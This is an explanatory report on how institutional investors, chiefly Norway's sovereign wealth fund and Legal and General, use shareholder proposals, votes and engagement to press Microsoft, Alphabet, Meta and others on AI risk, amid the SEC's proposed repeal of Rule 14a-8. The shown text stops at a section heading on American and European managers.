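# How institutional investors press technology companies on AI risk

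## How shareholders put pressure on a company

Several companies that build advanced AI, including Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, are publicly traded, and institutional investors own a large part of their shares. Institutional investors are organisations that invest other people's money, such as pension funds, insurers, sovereign wealth funds and fund managers. Some of them have asked the AI companies to manage AI risks better, or at least to disclose more about how they do it. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that the number of AI-related shareholder proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta reached double digits for the first time in 2026.

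US state law puts a company's board of directors in charge, and the board leaves daily decisions to executives, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026). Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few other matters, including mergers, changes to the company's charter and executive pay. On most other questions, such as whether to release a model or whom to sell it to, shareholders can only make requests of the company.

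### Investors and their tools

An asset owner, such as a pension fund or Norway's sovereign wealth fund, invests money for its own beneficiaries. An asset manager, such as the investment arm of Britain's Legal and General, invests on behalf of clients and often votes their shares too. An owner can decide for itself what it wants from a company, but a manager has many clients, who may disagree with one another and can take their money elsewhere.

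Institutional investors employ stewardship staff, who use the investor's rights and access to influence how companies are run. They write the investor's voting policy, meet directors and managers, and decide how to vote. Before each shareholder meeting, they read the proxy statement, the document in which a US company tells shareholders what they will vote on. A large fund may own shares in thousands of companies, many of which hold their meetings in the same few weeks of spring, so its staff can study only a fraction of the votes closely.

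Proxy advisers such as Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis analyse the items on each ballot and sell investors their recommendations. Investors can ignore the advice, so an adviser's support does not guarantee that a proposal will pass. The ADL, a Jewish civil rights group, opposed a human rights proposal at Microsoft's 2025 meeting and complained that a major proxy adviser had backed it. More than 70% of the votes still went against the proposal.

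An investor usually starts by publishing general expectations for every company it owns. It then talks directly with the company's board or managers, usually in private. Privacy makes it easier for a company to make concessions, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to check what the investor asked for or obtained. Occasionally a deal becomes public. In 2022 a Catholic congregation withdrew a proposal asking whether Microsoft's lobbying matched its stated principles, including those on AI, in return for a promise of better disclosure, according to Open MIC's *Microsoft Pledges to Improve Lobbying Disclosures in Agreement with Investors* (2022). The proposal never went to a vote, so vote counts don't reflect whatever it achieved.

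If talks fail, the investor can support a shareholder proposal, file one of its own, or vote against directors. A vote against a director does not show why the investor objects, but directors need the votes. At Microsoft, for example, each director must win a majority of the votes cast.

Selling the shares is the last resort, and many of the largest investors can hardly use it. An index fund has to hold the companies in its index, so it cannot sell Microsoft over a disagreement about AI. An investor that does sell gives up its vote and its access to the company, and the buyer may have no interest in AI risk.

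### A proposal from filing to vote

Few shareholders attend annual meetings. Most authorize a company official to vote their shares as they instruct, and this authority is called a "proxy". Because most votes are in before the meeting, a proposal that shareholders first hear of there has almost no chance of passing. Rule 14a-8 addresses this problem by requiring companies to print qualifying shareholder proposals in the proxy statement. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted the first version of the rule in 1942. According to the Congressional Research Service, the SEC reasoned that a proxy statement misled shareholders if it left out a proposal that managers knew was coming.

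Filing a shareholder proposal takes little money. The SEC's *Procedural Requirements and Resubmission Thresholds under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8* (2020) requires a shareholder to have held at least $2,000 of stock for three years, $15,000 for two, or $25,000 for one. Shareholders cannot pool their holdings to reach a threshold, and each may submit only one proposal per meeting. They must also offer to meet the company between 10 and 30 days after filing. Carpenter Wellington's *Shareholder Proposals in Proxy Statements* notes that the proposal and its supporting argument together may run to 500 words. Because the thresholds are low, an individual or a religious order can bring a proposal to a shareholder vote, and large institutions often exert their influence by voting on proposals that others wrote.

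The company may try to exclude the proposal. The rule contains 13 substantive grounds for doing so. Proxy Preview's *Contesting Proposals at the SEC* lists among them that the company has already substantially done what the proposal asks, that the proposal duplicates another, and that it deals with "ordinary business operations" or micromanages the company. A company can also exclude a repeat of a recent proposal that drew less than 5% support if shareholders have voted on it once, less than 15% if twice, and less than 25% if three or more times.

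Ordinary business is among the most important grounds for excluding a shareholder proposal. It is hard to apply because a product can be both routine business for its maker and a public controversy. A federal appeals court faced this problem in 1970, after Dow Chemical refused to print a proposal that it stop making napalm. SEC staff had sided with the company without identifying which exclusion applied. A proposal that a company stop selling AI to an army would raise much the same problem.

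For decades SEC staff informally refereed disputes over whether a company could exclude a shareholder proposal. The company had to notify the SEC and give its reasons. It usually also asked for a no-action letter, which said that the staff would not recommend enforcement if the company excluded the proposal. These letters were not binding, but companies rarely excluded a proposal without one. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft in Rare Move Skips SEC Input to Bar Investor Plan* (2025) reported that Microsoft did so in October 2025. John Chevedden, who frequently files proposals, had proposed that the board have an independent chairman. Microsoft asked the SEC in August for permission to exclude the proposal, saying it had arrived late, but the government shut down before the SEC replied, and Microsoft excluded it without an answer. According to the law firm BCLP, Chevedden responded by urging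 shareholders to vote against the chair of the board's governance committee.

Chevedden did so through a notice of exempt solicitation, a public letter in which a shareholder can tell others how to vote without collecting their proxies. Filers also use these notices to campaign for proposals that do reach the ballot. For example, Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) supports a human rights proposal at Microsoft's meeting of 8 December 2026. Under the rules in Microsoft's proxy statement, a proposal needs a majority of the votes cast, not counting abstentions.

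Even a proposal that wins a majority usually does not bind the board. State law gives directors the power to manage the company, so the SEC concluded long ago that shareholders generally cannot order it to act. Filers therefore word nearly all proposals as requests, which lawyers call "precatory". The main exception is a proposal to amend the company's bylaws. A board may lawfully ignore a precatory proposal that passes, but its members must then face the same shareholders at the next election of directors, which is the main reason boards take the vote seriously. Boards also pay attention to proposals that lose, because the shareholders who gave a proposal 30% support, for example, may be ready to vote against a director.

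### Dual-class shares and adjusted support

None of this works well where founders also control the election of directors. In a dual-class structure, some shares, usually the founders', carry more votes than others. At Meta and Alphabet, these shares carry ten votes each. A founder who owned 13% of a company entirely in such shares would outvote the holders of the other 87% by about three to two. Glass Lewis put the founders' voting power in 2026 at 60.8% at Meta and 52.9% at Alphabet, although they owned less than 20% of each company's economic value.

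A proposal that Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes cannot pass, since all the other shareholders together have 39.2% of the votes. The headline result is then a poor guide to what those other shareholders think. Adjusted support corrects for this by leaving out the votes of controlling insiders:

adjusted support = votes for ÷ (all votes − votes held by insiders)

In 2026, Meta's shareholders voted on a proposal to give every share one vote, and 26.5% of the votes were in favour. If Zuckerberg's 60.8% all went against it, about 68% of outside votes backed the proposal (26.5 out of 39.2). A similar proposal at Alphabet got 31.2% of all votes, which by the same calculation is about 66% of outside votes (31.2 out of 47.1).

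The calculation assumes that all insiders vote against and that everyone votes. Unanimous insider opposition is a safe guess for a proposal that would end the founder's control. It is less safe on other subjects, and any insider votes in favour would make the true outside figure lower. The assumption of full turnout is certainly false, but the direction of the error is known. Suppose holders of a fifth of Meta's outside votes did not vote. The votes cast would then be 92.2% of all votes, and the 26.5% of them in favour would be 24.4% of all votes. Outsiders would have cast 31.4% of all votes, so support among outsiders who voted would be 78%. As a share of all outside votes, cast or not, it would be 62%.

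Campaigners quote such figures to show that a defeated proposal had wide backing. For instance, the letter from Investor Advocates for Social Justice cites a vote at the software company Palantir in which 56% of non-insider investors supported a human rights assessment. Adjusted support can embarrass a controlling founder, but it has no legal effect and so cannot remove one.

### The proposed repeal of Rule 14a-8

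On 17 November 2025, SEC staff announced that they would not answer most no-action requests to exclude shareholder proposals for the season ending in September 2026. Deloitte's *SEC Releases Statement Related to Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2025) quotes their explanation, which was a shortage of time and resources after the government shutdown. If a company declared that it had a reasonable basis for excluding a proposal, it could still get a letter saying that staff did not object, but staff would rely on that declaration alone.

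SEC staff continued to review requests to exclude a proposal on one ground, that it is improper under state law. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had suggested in October 2025 that companies might use this ground to exclude all non-binding proposals under Delaware law, but no company tried. About 65% of S&P 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware. The staff stopped answering requests of any kind on 14 August 2026, under the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026), though companies must still file a notice when they exclude a proposal.

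The Council of Institutional Investors asked the SEC for a reversal before the season ended, in its *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* (2026). Some filers sued, and by late February companies had settled two of three cases by agreeing to print the proposal, according to *Rule 14a-8 Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Atkins later argued that the season "did not create the chaos that many feared". His evidence, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*, was that exclusions were in line with earlier years and filers brought only six lawsuits.

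Amazon's record suggests that the absence of SEC staff did matter. In 2025 the company tried to exclude twelve proposals, and the staff agreed with it on five. Filers withdrew three, and the other four reached the ballot over Amazon's objection. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and Glass Lewis found that none of them went to a vote. Seven proposals at one company are a small sample, and they may have been weaker than the previous year's. Still, market-wide totals like those Atkins cited could hold steady while companies exclude proposals that would once have reached the ballot.

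On 16 September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8. Its main legal argument is that Congress gave it power over the solicitation of proxies, which it now believes does not include deciding which subjects shareholders may vote on. It considers that a matter for the states. On policy, the SEC argues in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) that the rule's original justifications have not held up and that a federal rule has kept state law from developing. Atkins (2026) wrote in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8* that the repeal "is not an attempt by the Commission to silence shareholders" and that competition between states for companies would produce sensible rules.

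The legal argument conflicts with *SEC v. Transamerica*, a 1947 precedent in which a federal appeals court upheld the SEC's authority to issue the rule. Opponents also doubt that the states will fill the gap in shareholders' favour. In Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment*, investor advocates said they feared a "race to the bottom" among Delaware, Texas and other states. The worry is reasonable, since a state that wants to attract companies has to please their boards.

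The two sides also disagree about costs and benefits. The SEC expects repeal to save about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal, but does not put a dollar value on any losses. James McRitchie, a shareholder activist who opposes repeal, objects to that omission. In *Lobby Day*, McRitchie (2026) calls proposals a cheap early-warning system and cites research linking the passage of a governance proposal to a 1.3% rise in the share price beyond what the market would predict. That benefit is large if real, but it comes from proposals on matters such as shareholder rights, so it does not show that AI proposals bring benefits that exceed their costs.

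The SEC also proposed two changes that would make the repeal harder to work around. A shareholder who could no longer use the company's proxy statement might still raise a proposal at the meeting and solicit votes at its own expense. Currently, if that shareholder solicits the holders of enough shares, it can stop managers from using the proxies they hold to vote on the proposal as they like. The first change, an amendment to Rule 14a-4(c), would let managers vote those proxies as they like unless each shareholder ticked a box to forbid it. The second would end notices of exempt solicitation, the public letters that Chevedden and the Microsoft campaigners used.

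Companies can keep the old arrangement voluntarily, and Microsoft has agreed to do so through 2027. Holloway (2026), in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*, reported the agreement a week after the SEC's announcement. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that files many proposals, won the agreement in a settlement, according to Mr. CorpGov (2026), in *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*. The group filed the same request at Procter & Gamble and Oracle. Microsoft normally holds its annual meeting in December, so the agreement should cover one annual meeting after the 8 December 2026 meeting.

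Public comment on the proposed repeal of Rule 14a-8 closed on 20 November 2026. By 1 December the SEC had not taken a final vote, though McRitchie thought one could come before the 2027 season of annual meetings. The rule remains in force unless the SEC votes to repeal it, so companies must still print proposals that qualify. But SEC staff no longer give a view on which ones do, and a shareholder who disputes an exclusion may have to sue.

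## Norway's sovereign wealth fund: its AI expectations and its votes

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the Government Pension Fund Global, invests the country's oil wealth for current and future generations. It is run by Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), part of the central bank, under a mandate from the finance ministry. The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), or $2.3 trillion, according to Jornal Económico's *Noruega* (2026). It owns shares in about 7,200 companies, according to ESG News' *Norway Wealth Fund Faces NGO Scrutiny Over Climate Voting Record*. Its stakes are valuable but carry few votes. For example, Fouche and Adomaitis reported for Reuters that in June 2025 it held 1.35% of Microsoft, worth $50 billion, and that only its Nvidia holding was larger.

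Nicolai Tangen, chief executive of Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), and Carine Smith Ihenacho, its chief governance and compliance officer, signed NBIM's *Responsible investment 2025* in February 2026. In it, Smith Ihenacho describes NBIM as a minority shareholder that does not "dictate operational decisions" but has good access to companies because it is large and invests for the long term.

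### The 2023 view on responsible AI

In August 2023 Tangen and Smith Ihenacho, with NBIM's corporate governance team, published a view on how companies should handle AI. They expected great opportunities but also "severe and uncharted risks" to companies and to the people their products affect. The harms they listed included loss of privacy, discrimination, and large-scale misinformation or manipulation. The view applies to companies that use AI as well as those that build it, though Tangen and Smith Ihenacho thought developers and owners of AI systems had a particular responsibility.

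In its AI expectations, Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds the board of directors accountable. It says directors should weigh the competitive pressure to deploy AI against the risks, including risks to wider society, and should have enough expertise for the company's level of exposure. The board should also oversee a company AI policy that follows international standards, such as the OECD's AI principles, and make sure staff put it into practice.

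On transparency and explainability, the fund says companies should be able to explain how they designed, trained and tested their AI systems, and how those systems "align with human values and intent". They should give trusted third parties, such as auditors or regulators, enough information to verify a system and assess its risks. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system and have some remedy if it harms them.

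The fund expects the most of companies on risk management. They should evaluate a system's limitations and what would happen if it failed, ensure effective human oversight and control, and add further controls where a system could pose particularly severe risks. The fund also expects independent parties to verify and regularly audit AI systems and the processes for managing their risks.

Taken literally, these demands would tightly constrain a company that builds the most advanced models. But Tangen and Smith Ihenacho did not define a severe risk, set a deadline, or say how often audits should happen or who should do them. A company could claim to meet most of the view without changing much.

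They also wanted governments to regulate AI. They argued that comprehensive rules benefit a long-term investor with small stakes across the market, because rules make markets more predictable, clarify who is liable for harm and set safety standards. They noted that many experts and companies considered an international oversight body a suitable solution, but did not quite call for one themselves.

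NBIM has limited means of pursuing regulation. It says it does not engage with members of parliament or foreign governments and employs no lobbyists. It meets regulators and responds to public consultations. It says the 34 consultations it answered in 2025 were about corporate reporting, corporate governance, shareholder rights, and climate and nature disclosure, and does not mention AI.

The 2023 text was still on NBIM's website in July 2026, apparently unrevised, although NBIM had expected its view to evolve. In the meantime, NBIM updated its formal expectations of companies on human rights and climate and added new ones on consumer interests, according to its *Strategy 25 close out report*. The AI text is a "view" rather than a formal expectation, which may matter because, under its voting guidelines, NBIM assesses companies against its published expectations when it votes on shareholder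 proposals.

### Talks with boards

NBIM shared the AI view with the boards of 60 of its largest holdings. A year after NBIM published it, Smith Ihenacho was not satisfied with the response. "A lot of competence building needs to be done at board level", she told Reuters in August 2024. She wanted directors to understand as a group how their company used AI, where customers encountered it, and whether the company was high or low risk, but she did not think every board needed an AI expert.

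NBIM paid special attention to healthcare companies, because of AI's effect on consumers, and to the large technology companies that develop AI. Smith Ihenacho said it spent more time on governance structure with the technology companies, asking whether the board was involved and whether the company had a proper AI policy. These are sensible questions, but an involved board with a proper AI policy could still approve a dangerous product.

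It is hard to tell how far NBIM has taken these talks since, because its meeting figures have no category for AI. NBIM held 3,198 meetings with companies in 2025 and published how many covered each of its governance and sustainability topics. Climate change came up in 422, human rights in 84, data privacy in 16 and children's rights in 14. Any discussions of AI are counted under one of the existing topics or under "other".

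NBIM has also tried to measure whether its talks with companies about climate are effective. It compared companies it had pressed to adopt net zero targets with similar companies it had not approached. Of the companies it had pressed, 17% set science-based targets, a higher rate than among the others. This is weak evidence of influence because NBIM did not choose the companies at random. Its report contains nothing comparable for AI.

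### Votes at Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Palantir

NBIM's votes are easier to check than its talks with companies. Since 2021 it has published its decisions five days before each shareholder meeting, usually with a reason for each vote on a contested proposal. Smith Ihenacho believes other investors take notice. NBIM is working with researchers in Lausanne to find out whether early publication changes the results.

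The table shows how NBIM voted on the main proposals related to AI, data or human rights at five meetings.

| Meeting | Backed | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2024 | AI misinformation; operating in countries with human rights concerns | Sourcing of AI data; AI for oil and gas production |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Operating in countries with human rights concerns | Human rights risk assessment; oversight of AI data use; censorship in generative AI; AI for oil and gas production |
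| Meta, 2026 | Human rights due diligence; antisemitism and hate online; data protection in AI chatbots | External data used to develop AI; data centres and climate; executive pay tied to child safety |
| Palantir, 2026 | Human rights due diligence; human rights impact assessment | None |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Customer data privacy; outside assessment of AI misinformation | Audit committee oversight of AI risk; external data used to develop AI; AI's energy and water use |

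At these meetings, NBIM backed three of the thirteen proposals with AI in their titles and five of the six with human rights in their titles. The numbers are small, and the proposals differed in quality as well as subject. Still, the votes fit the idea that NBIM's long-standing expectations on human rights influence its voting more than its AI view does.

Norges Bank Investment Management's (NBIM's) published reasons for its votes on AI proposals are stock paragraphs, which identify the rule it applied but not the facts that led it to apply that rule. In 2024, it supported a proposal asking Microsoft for a report on AI misinformation, citing its rule that it will consider supporting reasonable disclosure requests where a company's reporting does not meet NBIM's needs. It opposed a proposal on AI data sourcing because Microsoft did not appear to have "significant gaps" in how it managed or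 reported the risk. NBIM used the same two paragraphs to explain its votes at the other companies.

NBIM reveals little in the reasons it gives for its votes. In 2024, for example, it opposed a proposal on Microsoft's sale of AI tools for oil and gas production because the proposal did not address a material risk or an important issue for the sector. In 2025 it opposed a proposal with the same title because Microsoft had no significant gaps in dealing with the risk. NBIM may have decided in the meantime that the risk was material, but it did not explain the change.

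Microsoft's 2025 meeting caused some confusion because Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) supported one human rights proposal and opposed another. NBIM's voting record shows that it voted for Proposal 8, which asked for a report on the risks of operating in countries with significant human rights concerns. It voted against Proposal 9, which asked Microsoft to assess its human rights checks, after reports that the Israeli military had used its products for mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. On 30 November 2025, Fouche and Adomaitis reported the vote for Proposal 8. Skjeseth (2025), in *Norway*, quotes a headline from the same day saying that the fund was backing Microsoft in a human rights vote, which was accurate for Proposal 9.

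NBIM therefore wanted Microsoft to disclose more about the countries it operates in, but saw no significant gaps in how the company managed the risk of customers misusing its products. These positions are compatible, but NBIM did not publish its reasons for the second.

In 2026 Norges Bank Investment Management took a harder line on human rights at two other companies, Meta and Palantir. It backed a proposal that Meta report on its human rights due diligence, the checks a company makes for harm to people. At Palantir's meeting on 3 June, listed in Norges Bank Investment Management's *Vår stemmegivning*, it backed all three shareholder proposals: one similar to the Meta proposal, one for a human rights impact assessment and one on political contributions. The Next Web's *Norway’s $2.3tn fund backs a human-rights review at Palantir* described the fund's advance announcement of its Palantir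 vote as a public signal as much as a vote.

NBIM may have thought Meta and Palantir had weaker checks than Microsoft, or it may have become stricter since 2025. Its vote at Microsoft's meeting on 8 December 2026 should help to show which, because Investor Advocates for Social Justice is campaigning there for a new version of the proposal NBIM opposed. NBIM's practice is to declare its votes five days before a meeting, so it should have declared this one by 3 December, but no news outlet appears to have reported it.

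At Alphabet's meeting on 5 June 2026, NBIM supported Proposal 11, which asked how gaps in oversight might let governments use Google's products for surveillance, censorship or targeting. According to *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026), Alphabet replied that its existing disclosures "already provide meaningful transparency". Marcela Pinilla of Zevin Asset Management, which led the campaign for the proposal, said NBIM's backing showed the concern was not limited to "a handful of investors". NBIM says it does not collaborate with other investors on votes, so it presumably decided separately from the campaign.

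Some of these votes closely match the 2023 view, in which Norges Bank Investment Management warned of misinformation and called for independent verification. It backed an outside assessment of how Alphabet limits AI-generated misinformation. The Meta proposal on chatbots was about privacy, another main concern in the view.

Other votes are harder to reconcile with NBIM's AI expectations. NBIM says boards are accountable for AI, yet it opposed adding AI risk to the duties of Alphabet's audit committee. It also says companies should be able to explain how they trained their AI systems, but it opposed all four proposals about the data used for AI, two at Microsoft and one each at Alphabet and Meta. NBIM can care about a proposal's subject and still consider the proposal unnecessary because the company already does enough. NBIM gave this stock reason in all five cases, but it did not say what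 Alphabet, Microsoft or Meta had done to satisfy it.

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) did not use its votes on directors to press these companies on AI. It supported every director at Alphabet and, according to its own record, every director at Palantir. At Meta it withheld support from one director, John Elkann, because it was concerned about how much time he could give to the job. At Microsoft it opposed Satya Nadella in both years because it does not want one person to be both chair and chief executive. NBIM does sometimes vote against directors over environmental or social risks, and in 2025 it did so at 35 companies, 28 over environmental risks and seven over social ones.

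NBIM also tried to give outside shareholders more influence in general by backing one vote per share at Alphabet and Meta. At Meta it also supported a proposal to publish voting results separately for each class of shares, which would largely remove the need to estimate how shareholders other than Mark Zuckerberg voted.

### Fewer proposals backed, and new ethics rules

NBIM supported 73 sustainability proposals across all companies in 2025, down from 160 in 2024, according to the pensions publication IPE. Fewer proposals reached a vote (316, compared with 472), and NBIM backed a smaller share of them (23%, compared with 34%). At the 2024 rate, it would have supported about 107 in 2025, so the drop in the number of proposals accounts for roughly three-fifths of the fall, and NBIM's greater selectivity for the rest.

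NBIM attributes the change to worse proposals, many of them "misdirected or lacking materiality". Smith Ihenacho added that rival proposals often pulled companies in opposite directions. Tangen (2026) told Norway's parliament in May, in *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, that the number of proposals calling for less action on climate and diversity has grown. An investor could reject all of those without changing its own standards. But NBIM has not published a measure of proposal quality, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from the proposals and how much from NBIM. Its totals also do not separate AI from other subjects.

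The Norwegian environmental group Future in Our Hands has made a related complaint about climate. It examined 23 of NBIM's votes at 12 oil and gas producers in 2025 and concluded that NBIM was failing to hold boards accountable, the area where investors have most influence. The same criticism could apply to NBIM's support for directors at AI companies.

NBIM has lost its strongest ethical sanction. Until November 2025, the central bank's executive board could exclude a company from the fund on ethical grounds, usually on the advice of an independent Council on Ethics. The government then appointed a committee to review the ethics rules and introduced temporary rules that let the central bank reverse earlier exclusions but not make new ones. Norges Bank Investment Management's *What is responsible investment?* explains that the council still monitors companies and can identify some for NBIM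 to follow up, but no longer recommends exclusions. The committee was due to report by 15 October 2026.

Amnesty International France's *Norvège. Des modifications du cadre éthique du fonds souverain* calls the proposed rule changes the most serious setback for the fund's human rights safeguards in 20 years. Amnesty fears they will weaken independent monitoring and reduce transparency. Tangen wrote in February 2026 that NBIM was continuing its responsible investment work during the review, with a focus on what is financially material. As part of that work, NBIM sold or declined to buy shares in 58 companies in 2025 because of sustainability risks. But it makes those decisions on financial grounds, and a company may be highly profitable while customers use its AI to violate human rights. The threat of exclusion gave such companies a reason to take NBIM's questions seriously, and the temporary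 rules have removed that threat.

### The risk of a fall in AI shares

The 2023 view is about how companies behave. NBIM's leaders have spoken more dramatically about a different risk, that AI shares are overpriced and will fall. A company could meet every demand in the view and still be a bad investment at its current price, or take reckless risks with AI while its share price kept rising.

Tangen told parliament in May 2026 that the fund had earned 1,614 billion kroner from the seven largest US technology companies over five years. As those companies rose in value, they became a larger part of the fund. At the end of 2025 its ten largest holdings, seven of them US technology companies, made up 21.3% of its equity investments. Tangen called this a concentration "the like of which we have never seen in the fund's history". He declined to say whether the shares were in a bubble.

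He was blunter in August 2026 at Arendalsuka, an annual festival of public debate. According to Digi.no's *Tangen*, he told the audience to prepare for a steep fall in the fund's value or, at worst, the loss of all of it. He pointed out that shares fell by 80% in the crash that began in 1929 and did not rule out a repeat. *Chok i Norge* (Hartung, 2026) reports a similar warning Tangen gave to the newspaper VG. If only the ten largest holdings fell by 80%, the fund's equity investments would lose about 17% of their value. The real loss would probably be larger, because a crash of that size would pull down other shares too.

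Tangen said that companies used to face different risks, but now a single cause could damage much of the portfolio at once. NBIM can do little about this by talking to boards or supporting shareholder proposals. It could hold fewer technology shares, but its mandate ties it closely to an index that gives them a large weight. On 2 September 2026 it raised the problem with the finance ministry in a letter, *Geopolitisk risiko og konsentrasjonsrisiko i aksjeindeksen for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2026), on geopolitical and concentration risk in the fund's equity index.

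The fund has earned so much from a few technology companies that it has a strong interest in their continued growth, which complicates its requests for responsible AI. Delaying a model to test it more thoroughly may prevent serious harm, but the company's shares may fall if investors expected faster growth. NBIM argues that responsible companies are worth more in the long run. The fund also owns shares in thousands of other businesses, so it would bear some of the losses if an AI company harmed the wider economy.

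## Legal and General, and how other asset managers compare

Legal and General (L&G) is a British insurer whose large asset management arm invests for pension schemes, individual savers and institutions. The arm managed £1.2 trillion at the end of 2025, according to Civil Society's *Jeannette Andrews* (2026). It used to be called Legal and General Investment Management (LGIM). In June 2024 the group's new chief executive, António Simões, announced that L&G would combine its public and private investment businesses, according to Zawya's *L&G hires PGIM executive to lead $1.5trln investment arm*.

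Michelle Scrimgeour ran LGIM when it set its AI policy in 2023, and Michael Marks was its head of investment stewardship. According to LGIM (2024), its stewardship team of 26 people cast 149,000 votes in 2023, or about 5,700 each. In September 2024 L&G hired Eric Adler to replace Scrimgeour (Scottish Financial Review, *L&G hires PGIM's Adler as CEO of asset management*, 2024), and he took over on 2 December (L&G, *Eric Adler*). Marks is still head of stewardship under Adler in an undated LGIM list of executives.

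### The 2023 expectations on AI

L&G published its AI expectations in October 2023, two months after Norway's fund published its view. John Hoeppner, then L&G's head of US stewardship, described them in LGIM's *CIO autumn update* (2023). Hoeppner said AI "raises the prospect of cataclysmic risks for humanity" but called the stewardship team optimists. L&G would apply the expectations both to companies that make AI and to those that use it, and would scrutinize the makers more closely.

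L&G asks each company to name a board member or committee accountable for AI risk and strategy. It also says the board should receive training at least once a year on the AI risks of the company's own business, and should consider bringing in outside experts.

The demands on risk management are longer. A company should assess the safety of its products at every stage of the business cycle, including their effects on human rights, its data sources and its clients. It should identify its high-risk AI systems, describe "current or future mitigation efforts", and consult outside groups and civil society about those systems. Companies exposed to high-risk systems should consider third-party assessments in addition to their own. People harmed by an AI system should have a reasonable way to complain or seek a remedy.

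L&G also wants AI systems to be explainable, by which it means that the board and relevant staff can describe a system's inputs, processes and outputs. It asks companies to disclose their AI governance and risk processes regularly, and to tell customers when a service uses AI.

Some of L&G's demands are easier to check than anything in the Norwegian fund's view, such as whether a company has named a responsible committee. But the demands are weakest on the most serious risks. A company need only "consider" an outside assessment of a high-risk system, a term L&G did not define, and it can meet the demand on mitigation by describing what it plans to do. It can also pass the test of explainability by describing what goes into a language model and what comes out, without knowing why the model gave a particular answer. Nothing in the list specifically addresses the cataclysmic risks that Hoeppner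 mentioned.

Hoeppner conceded that companies disclosed so little that L&G would at first struggle to tell whether they were meeting the expectations. If companies fell short, L&G would "escalate", but Hoeppner did not say when or how. L&G's climate programme is much firmer, setting minimum standards and voting against the chair of the board at companies that miss them. In 2023 it identified 342 companies for such votes.

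### Talks with four companies and a public vote against Apple

LGIM's *Active ownership* (2024) reports that L&G discussed AI with Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft in 2023, and L&G's *Governance* reports that the talks continued in 2024. Neither reports a result, though L&G does claim results on other subjects. In early 2024, for example, the Australian energy company APA told L&G that opposition from investors had firmed up its decision to set a target for emissions in its value chain. The AI talks may have achieved little, or they may not yet have achieved anything the companies would let L&G publish.

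The exception is Apple, where L&G reported the talks because they failed. The agenda for Apple's meeting of 28 February 2024 included a proposal for a report on the company's use of AI and any ethical guidelines it followed. L&G met Apple, which would not commit to disclosing more. L&G then announced that it would vote for the proposal, against management's advice.

L&G announces only some of its votes in advance, usually to put more pressure on a company or because the vote is contentious. LGIM (2024) explained that Apple "discloses very little about its approach to managing AI-related risks" and had published no principles for its use of AI. L&G thought this put Apple behind its peers and exposed it to regulatory and other risks. L&G also said Apple was one of a few companies with an outsized influence on how AI enters the economy.

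The announcement got attention partly because L&G was one of Apple's 25 largest shareholders, as City A.M.'s *Legal and General hits out at Apple's plan* noted. Another British manager, Abrdn (now Aberdeen), said it would vote the same way. Apple replied that it already provided "resources and transparency" on its approach to AI, according to UKTN's *UK investors push Apple for AI transparency* (2024). The proposal lost with 37.5% of the vote, and LGIM's *Quarterly engagement report* (2024) mentions no concession from Apple.

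L&G also criticized Amazon, saying in May 2024 that the company's reporting fell short of L&G's AI expectations and asking for more information on how Amazon educated its own people about AI risks. L&G supported a proposal for a new Amazon board committee on AI and human rights, but it did not announce any vote against a director before the shareholder meeting.

### L&G's votes on other AI proposals

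Lindsey Stewart and River Meng of the research firm Morningstar compared how asset managers voted on 15 AI proposals at US companies between late 2023 and early 2025. L&G supported 11 of them, according to the voting records in Stewart and Meng (2025), *Investor Views on AI Oversight*. (Elsewhere they quote a reason L&G gave for opposing one of the 11, on Alphabet's targeted advertising, but the same words appear under a different Alphabet proposal, so this is probably a copying error.)

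Three of L&G's four votes against were at Microsoft. In December 2024, L&G opposed a proposal for a report on AI misinformation because it considered Microsoft a leader in disclosing and reducing the risks of generative AI. At the same meeting, it supported a proposal for a report on the data Microsoft uses to train AI. Norway's fund voted the opposite way on both. The two investors could read the same company disclosures, but each thought Microsoft had done enough on one subject and not the other. Microsoft could reasonably conclude that its large shareholders disagreed about what they wanted.

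The fourth vote seems inconsistent with L&G's own expectations. A 2024 proposal asked Alphabet to state in its audit committee's charter that the committee was responsible for overseeing AI. L&G's first demand of any company is that it name a board member or committee to oversee AI, yet L&G voted against the proposal, saying Alphabet's existing board structure appeared adequate. Aviva, another British manager, supported the proposal because it gave specific directors responsibility without creating a new structure.

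### AI's growth and emissions goals

In May 2026 shareholders asked Amazon, Meta and Alphabet to explain how they would reconcile their climate commitments with data centres' growing demand for electricity, as García Villarejo (2026) reported in *La IA abre un nuevo frente climático para las grandes tecnológicas*. L&G reportedly backed these proposals. Its support would follow from its climate policy, since its AI expectations do not mention energy. L&G counts technology among the 20 sectors it considers critical to the climate and expects companies in those sectors to tie part of executive pay to climate goals.

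Norway's fund opposed proposals of this kind at Meta and Alphabet that season. The case for such proposals at Meta has since grown stronger. In November 2026 Meta confirmed that it would reconsider its climate targets after its emissions grew 45% in 2025 (BusinessGreen, *Meta to re-evaluate 'timelines' for 2030 net zero goal*, 2026). Barrett (2026), in *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar*, attributed the rise to the race to build AI.

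### The split between American and European managers

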